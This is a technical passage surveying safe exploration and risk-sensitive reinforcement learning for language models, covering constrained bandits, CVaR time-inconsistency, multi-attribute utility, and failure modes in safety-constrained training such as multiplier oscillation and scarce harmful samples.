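ignoring logarithmic factors. Here τ is the cost limit and c₀ is the safe action's cost. The average loss per round shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so the learner approaches the best safe policy.

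The bound gets worse as the safe action's cost approaches the limit, because the learner can experiment only within the gap between the two. In the example, this gap is 0.4. If the safe action cost 0.45 instead of 0.1, the gap would be 0.05 and the bound would be eight times as large. The learner could then choose an action with a pessimistic cost of 0.6 only a third of the time.

Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, sharpened the bound by including the safe action's reward, r₀, on a scale where the highest possible reward is 1:

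(1 + (1 − r₀) / (τ − c₀)) · d · √T

Respecting the limit therefore sacrifices less reward when the safe action is also useful. The paper also proves that, over enough rounds, any learner incurs a loss of the order of (1 − r₀) / (τ − c₀)² on the hardest problems, so a small gap between c₀ and τ remains difficult even with a better algorithm.

The gap also explains why OPLB uses intervals of different widths. Proofs about optimistic learners usually require the chosen policy's estimated reward to be at least as high as the best policy's true reward. Pessimism about cost can exclude the best policy, and then this condition may fail.

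Suppose the safe action has a reward of 0.4 and a cost of 0.45, and a new action has a true reward of 0.9 and a true cost of 0.5, just within the limit. The learner has estimated the new action's reward and cost correctly, but with intervals of plus or minus 0.1. Because the new action's cost could be as high as 0.6, the learner can choose it only a third of the time and must choose the safe action otherwise. The optimistic reward of this mixture is 1.0/3 + 0.4 × 2/3, or 0.6. If a familiar third action has a known reward of 0.7 and a known cost of 0.5, the learner will always choose that one instead. It therefore never narrows the intervals for the new action, and it loses 0.2 in reward every round.

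The 2024 algorithms keep the cost interval at its statistical width and multiply the width of the reward interval by

1 + 2 · (1 − r₀) / (τ − c₀)

which is 25 here. The new action's optimistic reward rises to 3.4 and the mixture's to 1.4, so the learner keeps experimenting. No real reward can exceed 1, so 3.4 isn't a believable estimate. It is a bonus large enough to make up for the caution about cost. With the original safe action, which costs 0.1, the multiplier is only 4.

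### Limits on averages and on single outcomes

OPLB limits the average cost of a policy, so the policy can often choose an action whose own cost is over the limit. In the first example, the new action might have a true cost of 0.6, and the learner could still choose it in 80% of rounds because the safe action would compensate in the rest. When the cost is harm, this is the same weakness as in Safe RLHF, where cautious answers can offset dangerous ones.

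Pacchiano and colleagues also studied a stricter rule, under which every chosen action must have an average cost within the limit. If the actions are unrelated, no learner can explore under this rule, because it can learn a new action's cost only by trying it. Exploration becomes possible when there are intermediate steps between the safe action and the new one, such as increasing doses of a drug.

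Even an action with an acceptable average can sometimes turn out badly. Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026), in *Safety by Design*, therefore limit the cost that actually occurs. In their model, the learner chooses a dose, and a larger dose increases the reward, the cost and the unpredictability of both. If g is the strength of the dose's effect, from 0 to 1, the learner may choose it when

g · ( mean cost + κ · √(2 · log(1/δ)) ) ≤ τ

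The mean cost is measured at full dose, κ is the size of the noise, and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding the limit. With a mean cost of 0.3, a κ of 0.1, a δ of 1% and a limit of 0.5, the strongest permitted dose has a g of 0.83. A limit on average cost would allow the full dose, but the cost would then exceed 0.5 about 2.3% of the time if the noise were normally distributed.

Dragazis and Pacchiano's learner is still optimistic about reward, but it estimates the mean cost at the top of its confidence interval. Across ten cost limits, it exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds, compared with 13% to 24% for a learner that limited only the average cost. They acknowledge that this comparison is not entirely fair, because the other method was not designed to control single outcomes.

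### Safety in every episode

An agent that takes many steps needs a safety limit on the whole task. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) extends the optimistic-pessimistic approach to this case. It requires the expected total of a safety score to reach a minimum in every episode, and it assumes a known safe policy whose expected total exceeds that minimum by a margin ξ.

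At each step, their learner gives an action a probability proportional to

exp( [ optimistic reward + exploration bonus + λ · pessimistic safety ] / κ )

where κ is now a setting that controls how random the policy is. A larger λ makes the policy more cautious. Before each episode, the learner searches for a small λ that still meets the pessimistic limit, repeatedly halving the range of candidates. If even the largest λ fails, it runs the safe policy and collects more data. The number of these fallback episodes grows at most with the logarithm of the total, so doubling the number of episodes adds only a fixed amount to the bound.

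With high probability, every policy the learner runs meets the limit. The regret over K episodes grows with √K, and its main term is divided by ξ, so learning is again slow when the safe policy has little margin. Earlier methods for large problems of this kind either broke the limit or needed computation that grew exponentially with episode length.

The proof covers one constraint and a fixed starting situation, whereas chat prompts vary. Developers could treat the random draw of a prompt as the first step of the episode, but the guarantee would then cover only the average over prompts.

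A learner can also switch to a fallback policy in the middle of an episode. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), the learner adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the next action and then following the fallback. If the total would reach the budget, the fallback takes over. Ignoring discounting, with a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 6, the learner may take an action with an estimate of 3 but not one with an estimate of 5. With high probability, every episode stays within the budget, provided that the learner's model of its environment is well calibrated.

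### ORAC and the guarded maze

Caution about cost can also prevent a learner from finding the safe solution. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) show this in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, using a small maze with two paths to a goal. The short path earns more reward and usually costs 2, but 20 if a guard is present. The long path always costs 4. The average cost in the worst 5% of episodes is limited to 5.

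If the guard appears 15% of the time, the short path has an average cost of 4.7, which is within the limit, but a cost of 20 in its worst 5% of episodes, so a risk-averse learner should take the long path. An existing risk-averse algorithm, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), often took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues think it overestimated the cost of the long path and didn't explore enough to correct the mistake.

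Their remedy is Optimistic Risk-averse Actor-Critic (ORAC), which keeps the risk-averse policy as the final product but collects experience with a different one. The exploring policy shifts each action towards higher values of

optimistic reward − weight · optimistic cost

Here, optimism about cost means assuming it is low. ORAC trains several quantile critics, lowers each estimated quantile according to how much the critics disagree, and averages the worst quantiles. Its exploring policy is therefore optimistic about model uncertainty but still averse to spread in outcomes, whereas OPLB is pessimistic about uncertain costs.

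The weight on cost also changes from step to step. It equals the Lagrange multiplier on cost from the main training procedure, plus the optimistic cost, minus the limit, with a minimum of zero. If the multiplier is 3 and the limit is 5, an optimistic cost of 4 gives a weight of 2, and an optimistic cost of 7 gives a weight of 5. The shift towards optimistic actions falls to zero by the end of training.

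| Chance of a guard | Average cost of short path | Runs where WCSAC learned the long path | Runs where ORAC did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 4.7 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 10% | 3.8 | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

A risk-neutral algorithm took the short path in every run.

McCarthy and colleagues also tested ORAC on two robot navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium and on CityLearn, a simulation in which the agent manages a building's energy use despite occasional power cuts. Each cell in the next table gives the reward, followed by the average cost over the stated worst fraction of episodes.

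| Task | Worst fraction | Cost limit | WCSAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 50% | 10 | 33.8, 8.7 | 34.2, 8.9 |
| PointGoal1 | 25% | 10 | 32.1, 10.6 | 32.8, 10.0 |
| PointButton1 | 50% | 10 | 14.2, 11.9 | 13.9, 9.6 |
| PointButton1 | 25% | 10 | 10.1, 11.4 | 11.2, 12.7 |
| CityLearn | 5% | 720 | −1,418, 700 | −1,299, 703 |

ORAC earned more reward on four of the five rows, but on the robot tasks the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. In the hardest setting, PointButton1 at 25%, both algorithms exceeded the limit. The improvement on CityLearn was clearer, although the risk-neutral algorithm earned far more there (−606) with a policy whose worst-case cost rose to 861.

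ORAC aims for a policy that is safe once training ends, but McCarthy and colleagues state that it does not guarantee safe exploration, so it may meet the guard many times during training. Unsafe exploration is acceptable in a simulator. It may also be acceptable for a chat model whose exploratory answers go only to a scoring program, but not for an agent that explores on live systems or a model that learns from real users.

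### A language model that stays within the limit

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets the stricter standard for a language model by requiring every policy that runs during training to meet the safety limit, including the slightly altered copies used to find improvements. Raters compare the current policy's responses with those from these copies, and their choices show which parameter changes help.

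The method adds a multiple of log(margin) to the reward, where the margin is the distance between the average safety score and its required minimum. This term replaces a penalty proportional to harm. The logarithm falls without limit as the margin approaches zero, so it pushes the policy away from the boundary. The method uses a pessimistic estimate of the margin and keeps each update small enough that the margin shrinks by at most half.

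They tested it on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, against a method that adjusts a penalty on harm, as Safe RLHF does. That method broke the limit in 43.5% of its updates, while theirs never broke it in three runs. Their method raised helpfulness from 2.39 to 2.74 and the other reached 2.94, so staying within the limit meant giving up about a third of the gain.

The experiment supports pessimism about harm but not optimism about helpfulness, because the method uses its estimate of helpfulness without adjusting it for uncertainty. Training adjusted only eight parameters, but the settings imply that a full run would need about 157 million simulated judgments.

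### Do the assumptions hold for language models?

These guarantees depend on a safe action, honest feedback, reliable intervals and a simple relationship between actions and scores. Language-model training only partly meets each condition.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025), which sorts research on safe exploration by its assumptions, points out that without some extra assumption, such as the existence of a safe fallback, a learner may only be able to guess. Refusing is the obvious fallback for a language model, but it can cause harm too, since a parent who gets no answer about a dose may guess. Developers could instead fall back on an earlier model that has passed a safety test, as Chittepu and colleagues suggest for HC-RLHF.

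The 2024 regret bound weakens as the safety limit gets stricter. Suppose the limit on the probability of severe harm is one in 10,000, and a refusal has no chance of causing severe harm and a reward of 0.1. The bound is then about 9,000 times as large as it would be without the limit. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it guarantees nothing until the number of rounds exceeds 81 million times d². The theory is therefore least useful for rare, severe harm, where the case for caution is strongest.

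A bandit learner observes the true cost of each action plus noise that averages out over time. A cost model's mistakes don't average out, because it gives the same response the same wrong score every time. Raters can also share mistakes, and if they keep overlooking a tenfold overdose, more ratings only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. Chen and colleagues' experiment couldn't reveal such errors, because the same cost model generated the safety judgments and measured the result. Developers who send promising responses to raters between rounds can get closer to the theory by choosing only responses whose pessimistic harm estimate is within the limit, and by having experts check those responses.

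The intervals must contain the true values, because even one that doesn't can break the limit. If the new action in the first example had a true cost of 0.9, choosing it 80% of the time would give an average cost of 0.74. An ensemble of cost models can produce an interval this wrong when its members share an error.

OPLB and Kitamura and colleagues' method both assume that scores are weighted sums of known features. As with a Bayesian last layer, this fails if a right and a wrong dose have nearly identical features, because evidence that one is safe wrongly narrows the interval for the other. Pacchiano and colleagues' 2024 paper also covers more complicated relationships between features and scores. Its bound for these depends on the *eluder dimension*, roughly the length of the longest series of actions in which the results of earlier actions never determine the value of the next. This extension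 limits only average cost and requires the true reward and cost functions to belong to families the learner knows in advance.

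## Inconsistent choices when helpfulness and harm are judged separately

A bandit learner's optimism about reward and pessimism about cost fade as its confidence intervals narrow. An agent with a split attitude to outcome spread, by contrast, would gamble on helpfulness and avoid gambles on harm even if it knew every probability exactly. It can do so coherently if it judges helpfulness and harm together. If it judges them separately, it can choose a pair of options with lower total scores, at the same probabilities, than another available pair.

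### One utility function with two curves

Multi-attribute utility theory deals with decisions that have several kinds of consequence, such as the cost and safety of an airport. It gives each combination of consequences a single utility and ranks gambles by their average utility. Raiffa and Keeney (1975) brought the theory together in *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*.

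Take the utility

u(h, c) = h² − c²

where h is helpfulness and c is harm, both from 0 to 10. Squaring a reward makes an agent risk-seeking and squaring a cost makes it risk-averse, so this agent has a split attitude, yet it maximises an ordinary expected utility. Its preferences never go in circles, and it never picks an option when another is better in every case.

In *Risk Independence and Multiattributed Utility Functions*, Keeney (1971) defined a separate measure of risk aversion for each attribute, with the others held fixed. The measure is −u″/u′, where u′ is the slope of the utility function and u″ is the rate at which that slope changes. Positive values mean risk aversion and negative values mean risk seeking. In the example, the measure is −0.2 at a helpfulness of 5 and +0.2 at a harm of 5, with harm counted as a negative score so that higher scores are better.

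If the total score is the sum of a curve for helpfulness and a curve for harm, the attitude to risk in each is the same at every level of the other. Keeney calls this condition risk independence. Real preferences may not satisfy it. For example, a developer might welcome gambles on helpfulness in a harmless story but not in an answer that already contains a dangerous detail.

Friedman and Savage had a harder time explaining why the same people buy insurance and gamble, because their single utility curve for money had to be concave in some ranges and convex in others. When helpfulness and harm are scored separately, each score can have its own curve.

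This defence covers curved utilities but not CVaR, which is not the average of any fixed utility.

### Two separate choices that add up badly

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed the danger of judging choices separately in *The framing of decisions and the psychology of choice* (1981). Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated their experiment with slightly different amounts in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (2009). Participants made two decisions at once, knowing that both would count. The first was between a sure gain of £2.40 and a 25% chance of winning £10. The second was between a sure loss of £7.50 and a 75% chance of losing £10.

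Many people take the sure gain and gamble on the loss. In the original experiment, 60% did so for small real stakes and 73% for large imaginary ones. In the later version, this pair of choices gives a 25% chance of winning £2.40 and a 75% chance of losing £7.60. Gambling on the gain and taking the sure loss gives a 25% chance of winning £2.50 and a 75% chance of losing £7.50. Both possible results are 10p better, so economists call the first pair *dominated*. Because the gambles are independent, the dominated pair can still turn out better on a given occasion, but nobody who prefers more money has a reason to choose it.

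A split attitude is the reverse of this human pattern, but an agent with it can fall into the same trap with slightly different numbers. Suppose the agent must choose between a sure helpfulness of 2.5 and a 25% chance of 9.6, and also between a sure cost of 7.6 and a 75% chance of 10. If it squares each score, it values the helpfulness gamble at 23.0 and the sure 2.5 at 6.3, so it gambles. It counts the sure cost as 57.8 and the cost gamble as 75, so it takes the sure cost.

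| Pair of choices | Net score, 25% of the time | Net score, 75% of the time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble on helpfulness, sure cost | 9.6 − 7.6 = 2.0 | 0 − 7.6 = −7.6 | −5.2 |
| Sure helpfulness, gamble on cost | 2.5 − 0 = 2.5 | 2.5 − 10 = −7.5 | −5.0 |

The agent gives up 0.1 points of average helpfulness to take one gamble and accepts 0.1 points of extra average harm to avoid another. The opposite pair of choices would have given it about the same risk and a higher average score. Even raising the scores to the power of 1.1, instead of squaring them, produces the same choices.

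With squared scores, the waste can be much larger. The agent would prefer a 25% chance of 10 points of helpfulness to a certain 4.9, and a certain 8.6 points of harm to a 75% chance of 10. Together, these choices give a 25% chance of a net score of 1.4 and a 75% chance of −8.6. The opposite choices would give a 25% chance of 4.9 and a 75% chance of −5.1, which is 3.5 points higher in each case.

Rabin and Weizsäcker prove that anyone who judges independent decisions separately will choose a dominated combination for some pair of them, unless that person's risk aversion is constant. Risk aversion is constant if adding the same amount to every outcome of a gamble never changes how much the person would give up to avoid it. Among expected utility functions, only linear and exponential ones have this property. If helpfulness and harm count on one scale, an agent that seeks risk in helpfulness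 and avoids it in harm lacks this property, because its risk attitude differs between parts of the scale. A single dominated pair makes the whole set of choices dominated, which matters for a policy that makes millions of them.

In their London laboratory, 28% of the 53 participants who made the two decisions separately for real money chose the dominated pair. Another 45 participants saw the four possible combinations with the totals already worked out, and none of them chose the dominated pair.

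### Does harm have a fixed price?

Subtracting harm from helpfulness means that each point of harm cancels one point of helpfulness. If it instead cancels w points, the pair in the table is dominated only when w is between about 0.93 and 1.04. With w at 2, the split attitude's choices give a net score of −5.6 or −15.2, and the opposite choices give 2.5 or −17.5. A cautious developer could reasonably prefer the split attitude's choices because their worst case is milder.

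But that works only for these particular numbers. For any fixed w, dividing the costs by w recreates the problem. With w at 2, the agent would choose between a sure cost of 3.8 and a 75% chance of a cost of 5, take the sure cost, and end up with the same dominated net scores as before.

The choices are not a mistake when the amount of helpfulness needed to make up for a given harm varies. Under h² − c², an extra point of helpfulness is worth about nine times as much at a helpfulness score of 9 as at a score of 1. The net score therefore does not measure what the agent values, so a better net score is not a reason for the agent to change its choices.

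Developers therefore have to decide what their curves should represent. If they believe that one superb opening line is worth more than several decent ones, a convex curve expresses that belief and the helpfulness gamble is a good choice. If they value helpfulness minus harm multiplied by a fixed weight, separate curves lose some of that value, and any curve should be applied to the net score.

A curve on the net score can still combine two risk attitudes. Squaring the net score but keeping its sign makes an agent risk-seeking above zero and risk-averse below it. The dominated pair then averages −42.3 and the better pair −40.6, so the agent chooses the better pair. But this preference differs from the split attitude, because a harmful answer that is helpful enough falls in the risk-seeking part of the curve.

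### The same scores in different combinations

Separate judgement also ignores which helpfulness score comes with which harm score. Two policies can match on each score and still behave very differently:

| | Half of the answers | The other half | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy X | Helpfulness 9, harm 0 | Helpfulness 1, harm 8 | 9 or −7 |
| Policy Y | Helpfulness 9, harm 8 | Helpfulness 1, harm 0 | Always 1 |

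Any rule that reduces helpfulness to one number and harm to another, then adds them, gives these policies the same score, whether the numbers are means, averages of squares or CVaRs. Yet a developer who can screen out harmful answers should much prefer X, because screening X leaves its excellent answers, while screening Y leaves only dull ones. A developer who cannot screen and mainly fears low net scores should prefer Y.

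Keeney's main theorem shows how to express such a preference. If the attitude to each score is independent of the level of the other, the utility must have the form

u(h, s) = a(h) + b(s) + k · a(h) · b(s)

where s is safety, a and b are the curves for the two scores, and k is a constant. Suppose the curves run from 0 at the worse level in the table to 1 at the better one. Policy X then has an average utility of 1 + k/2, and Y has an average of 1 whatever k is. With k at 1, X wins by 1.5 to 1. With k at −0.5, it loses by 0.75 to 1.

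A positive k makes helpfulness worth more in a safer answer, just as multiplying the two scores does. Changing k doesn't affect the attitude to gambles on either score alone, so developers can choose the two curves first and then choose k.

Even an agent with constant risk aversion can choose badly when it judges correlated bets separately. Such an agent would pay to avoid a bet that wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. It would also pay to avoid the opposite bet on the same coin, although the two bets together always cancel out. Rabin and Weizsäcker note that a suitable series of correlated gambles can lead anyone who is not risk-neutral and judges them separately to choose a dominated combination.

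### Abandoning a plan halfway

CVaR causes a different inconsistency when a task has several steps. Suppose a coding agent has to update a live database and aims to minimize its average loss over the worst 20% of runs. In 80% of runs, the update works and there is no loss. In the other 20%, it corrupts some records, for a loss of 4. The agent can then restore a backup, which always adds 3 to the loss, or attempt a repair, which adds nothing 80% of the time and 10 otherwise.

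| When the agent applies its rule | Restore | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Before starting, to the cost of the whole run | 7 | 6 |
| After the corruption, to the remaining cost | 3 | 10 |

Before the agent starts, the worst 20% of runs are those in which the update corrupts records. Attempting a repair adds 2 on average in those runs, so the best plan is to attempt it. Once the corruption has happened, the worst 20% of the remaining outcomes are all failed repairs, so the agent restores the backup instead. This behaviour is *time-inconsistent*. Restoring the backup may be a sensible reaction to damaged data, but developers who calculated a CVaR of 6 in advance would get an agent with a CVaR of 7.

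Replanning can also make an agent less careful. Suppose 10% of runs end early in a failure with a penalty of 5. In the others, the agent can run a safety check with a penalty of 1.5, or skip it and accept a 2% chance of a penalty of 10. At the start, the worst 20% of runs average 3.25 with the check and 3.4 without it, so the agent plans to run it. If the run gets past the point of early failure, the worst 20% of the remaining outcomes average 1.5 with the check and 1.0 without it, so the agent skips it.

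*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes an alternative that applies the risk measure at every step instead of once to the total. This makes the agent consistent, and its best action depends only on its present situation, but the result is no longer the CVaR of the total. In the database example, taking the worst fifth twice leaves the worst 4% of runs, so the repair plan would have a value of 14, the average cost of those runs.

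### Which objectives working backward can optimise

Many reinforcement learning methods rely on working backward. They find the best last action in each situation, then the best action before it, given what will follow. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, asked which objectives this can optimise exactly, in tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. Among objectives that change continuously with the distribution of returns, they proved that the only ones are the mean and the exponential form

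(1/λ) · log E[ exp(λR) ]

where R is the total reward, or objectives that rank policies in the same way. This is the formula that Jiang and colleagues used for risk-seeking training on mathematics problems, with λ in place of η.

The proof relies on two requirements. *Independence* means that if one gamble ranks above another, mixing both with the same third gamble does not reverse the order. *Translation* means that adding the same amount to every outcome of both gambles does not reverse the order either.

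CVaR satisfies translation but not independence. After the corruption, it ranks restoring above repairing, but it ranks repairing higher when each option is mixed with an 80% chance of no corruption. The average of squared costs satisfies independence but not translation. With no earlier cost, restoring scores 9 and repairing scores 20, so restoring is better. After an earlier cost of 10, restoring scores 169 and repairing scores 160, so repairing is better.

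Distributional reinforcement learning, which learns the full distribution of returns, does not remove the limit. Marthe and colleagues show that it does not let working backward optimise any additional objectives exactly. Choosing actions by the lower quantiles of their returns can still speed up learning or improve the average return, but it does not guarantee the best lower tail for the whole task.

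When the same two requirements apply jointly to total helpfulness H and total harm C, an agent with a smooth utility can't be risk-seeking about helpfulness and risk-averse about harm. The only smooth utilities that meet the requirements are a weighted sum and an exponential of a weighted sum. For example, exp(H − C) is convex in both totals, so the agent is risk-seeking about both, and −exp(C − H) is concave in both, so the agent is risk-averse about both. The utility exp(H) − exp(C) would combine the two attitudes, but it makes the best next action depend on what has already happened. After 2 points of harm, further harm counts 7.4 times as much as before, while further helpfulness counts the same.

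This inconsistency affects agents, as well as chat models whose developers score whole conversations. It doesn't affect chat models that developers train on single responses, since each response is a single action.

### Keeping a record of past cost

The usual fix is to tell the agent how much cost it has already incurred. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) traces this idea to Bäuerle and Ott's 2011 work on CVaR. The search for the best policy can then be limited to policies that depend only on the current situation and this running total, instead of covering every policy that depends on the full history.

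The fix uses the formula that computes CVaR using a tail threshold. The agent starts with an allowance equal to the threshold, subtracts each cost from it, and minimises the average amount by which its costs exceed the allowance. In the database example, the optimal threshold is 4. The corruption uses up the whole allowance, so restoring would exceed it by 3 and repairing by 2 on average, and the agent attempts the repair as planned. If the agent had 3 points left when it found the same corrupted records, restoring would not exceed the allowance and repairing would exceed it by 1.4 on average, so it would restore.

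Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call this record the *stock*. They prove that working backward with the stock can optimise any expected utility in tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. They also cover CVaR and a risk-seeking counterpart. This is compatible with Marthe and colleagues' result because the agent now has more information. The method allows rewards with several components, so it can optimise a split utility such as H² − C² if the agent tracks both totals. In the video game Pong, a single trained agent could reach a range of final scores, and the researchers used the stock to specify which one they wanted.

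The record makes training harder because the agent has to learn what to do at every level of past cost. Marthe and colleagues report that the resulting algorithms need much more computation in practice. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) avoids the extra variable by using exponential utilities in place of CVaR, so its answer is approximate. A language-model agent usually has its earlier actions in its context, but not a cost model's scores for them, so developers would have to supply the total.

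Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, apply the repair to learning from human comparisons. Their agent keeps a threshold and subtracts the estimated reward so far from it. They also bound the agent's regret when an adversary reverses some of the comparisons. When the agent trains for its worst 5% of outcomes instead of the mean, the term for reversed comparisons becomes 20 times as large, while the term for ordinary learning becomes about 4.5 times as large. Consistent planning for the worst outcomes therefore needs especially reliable comparisons.

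### Checks on paper before training

Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, calls measuring preferences the weakest link in analysing decisions with several objectives, and surveys cases in which analysts tested a utility function on the people whose preferences it described. In one, researchers modelled how twenty US Air Force pilots used cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel to judge how safe it was to land. They then asked each pilot to choose one situation from each of forty pairs, and compared the answers with the choices the model implied.

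Developers can test a proposed reward in a similar way, using policies instead of landings:

1. Ask whether a point of harm always cancels the same amount of helpfulness. If it does, apply any curve to the net score.
2. Take several pairs of decisions, work out what the reward would choose in each, and write down the combined outcomes. Look for another combination that offers better results with the same chances.
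3. Choose between policies X and Y, first with a harm filter and then without one. If the developers prefer one of them, the reward needs a term that depends on both scores together.
4. For an agent, decide whether "the worst 20%" refers to single actions, whole tasks or everything that happens to one user. Then solve a two-step task twice, once as a complete plan and once by choosing again after the first step. If the answers differ, either give the agent a running total of its costs or apply the risk measure at every step and accept the extra caution.

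## Failures that appear in training, and tests that reveal them

A reward can pass all these checks and still produce a bad policy, because training relies on estimated scores and small batches. Most of these failures don't show up in the average scores, so developers have to look for each one separately.

### Unfamiliar answers and wrong harm scores

Training for high-variance answers moves the policy towards responses unlike those the cost model was trained on. Suppose an answer has a true cost of 1, and the cost model classifies any answer it scores below 0 as safe. If its errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, as they might for familiar answers, this one passes as safe 2% of the time. If the standard deviation is 2, it passes 31% of the time.

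Errors about helpfulness and harm then tend to occur together. Suppose 90% of a policy's answers are familiar to both models, and each model has a 1% chance of scoring such an answer far too favourably. For the other 10%, which are unfamiliar, the chance is 30%. Each model then makes a serious error on 3.9% of all answers. If the two models' errors were unrelated across all answers, both scores would be far too favourable on 0.15% of them. If the errors are unrelated only within each group, this happens on 0.91%, six times as often. Training reinforces these answers most strongly.

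Developers can test for this by grouping the policy's answers by novelty, which Yu and colleagues' prediction error could measure, and having an independent judge label each answer as harmful or safe. For each group, they then calculate the share of answers scored as safe by the cost model that the judge labelled harmful. If that share rises with novelty, the harm limit is weakest for the answers that variance-seeking favours. The sample should include high-reward answers as well as random ones, because training selects for high reward.

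The judge should be trained on different comparisons from the cost model, so that the two don't share errors. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), which tests how 19 models respond to biology questions, used several judge models and never had a judge grade a model from the same company. Experts should also check some answers.

### Training up to the limit

The most helpful answers to risky questions often carry some harm, so training tends to use up whatever harm the limit allows. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) gives a toy example with one helpful but risky answer and one safe answer. The best policy gives the risky answer exactly 30% of the time, which is the most the limit allows and leaves no margin for error. If training misses this target slightly, and is equally likely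 to miss in either direction, half of the trained policies break the limit.

Choosing between saved models makes this worse. Developers who save ten versions and release the most helpful one that passes the safety test will favour versions whose harm the test underestimated. They need a second test on prompts that were not used in training or in choosing the model. They should also repeat the training run a few times to see how much the final harm varies. If the standard deviation is 0.2 and the limit is 1, training to an internal limit of 0.6 leaves a margin of two standard deviations, so only about 2% of runs should exceed the real limit.

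Training with a safety margin can greatly reduce reward. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained simulated robots to run under a cost limit of 25. When trained to a stricter limit of 10, one algorithm reduced the average cost of its worst tenth of episodes to zero but earned a reward of 1,693. Runs trained to the full limit of 25 averaged 3,255 but broke the limit badly. Another algorithm failed on the same task even when trained to a limit of 5. Tetteh and Fleming ran each stricter setting only once.

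### A penalty that swings back and forth

The Lagrange multiplier on harm keeps rising until average harm has fallen to the limit. By then the multiplier is too high, and the policy becomes more cautious than it needs to be. The multiplier then drops too far and harm rises again. Developers release a single checkpoint from this cycle, and its average harm may exceed the limit even if the average over the whole cycle does not.

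Li, Ju and Shroff illustrate the cause with a simple problem in which two quantities each change in response to the other's distance from its ideal value. Each update multiplies their combined distance from the solution by √(1 + a²), where a is the step size times the strength of the link between them. If a is 0.1, the distance grows by 0.5% per update and doubles after about 140 updates. Smaller steps slow this outward spiral but don't stop it. In RLHF, the KL penalty stabilizes the policy but not the multiplier, so the usual guarantees apply only to an average over training.

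Their remedy, the optimistic primal-dual method, acts on a forecast of the next update. "Optimistic" has nothing to do here with giving uncertain responses higher scores. In their language-model experiment, they replaced the latest excess harm, g, with

2 · (current g) − (previous g)

Suppose average harm was 1.0 above the limit at the previous update and is 0.4 above it now. The ordinary rule keeps raising the multiplier. The new rule uses 0.8 − 1.0, or −0.2, so it starts lowering the multiplier before harm reaches the limit.

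Li and colleagues prove that, if the policy can assign any probabilities, the distance between the policy and multiplier and the best solution shrinks by a constant factor with each update. For a neural network, they prove only that training ends near the best policy, at a distance that depends on approximation errors. They tested the method on Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The method met the limit, while standard training ended up less safe. They chose large step sizes to make standard training unstable, so the test doesn't show how common the problem is at ordinary settings.

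Oscillation can also ruin a policy that stays within the limit. In one of Tetteh and Fleming's runs, a four-legged robot with an adjustable multiplier reached a reward of 2,715 during training but finished at −628. With a fixed multiplier, the reward averaged 2,656 over three runs.

Developers can detect oscillation by plotting the multiplier and the average harm over the last part of training, and by testing several late versions of the model instead of one. If only some versions meet the harm limit, whether the final model passes depends on when training stopped.

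### Too few harmful examples

A batch of 64 responses contains an average of 0.64 from the worst 1%. An estimate of the worst 1% from one batch therefore depends on a single response, and in 53% of batches that response isn't from the worst 1%. A sample of 1,000 responses contains ten from the worst 1% on average.

Bad responses become scarcer in training as the policy improves. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that ordinary training directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the policy generates it. Training on CVaR focuses on the worst responses but discards most of the samples to find them.

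They instead train a second model to write bad responses that the policy might still produce. It aims to give each response a probability proportional to

(policy's probability) · exp(−b · reward)

where b sets how strongly it prefers low rewards. Suppose b is 1, the policy writes an awful response with a reward of −5 once in 10,000 attempts, and its other responses all have a reward of 5. The second model would write the awful response 69% of the time. Training then lowers the policy's probability of the responses that the second model finds, alongside the usual updates for reward.

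In a small test, a model completed "This man is a" with up to two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of a swear word. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly and then almost stopped, while the new method kept reducing it at nearly the same average reward. The new method also improved the trade-off between reward and bad responses in models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues warn that a second model trained this way could do damage if stolen, and that a policy that starts out very safe may give that model too few bad examples to learn from.

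Safety tests that use one answer per prompt have the same shortage. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

| Model | Single most likely answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
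| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

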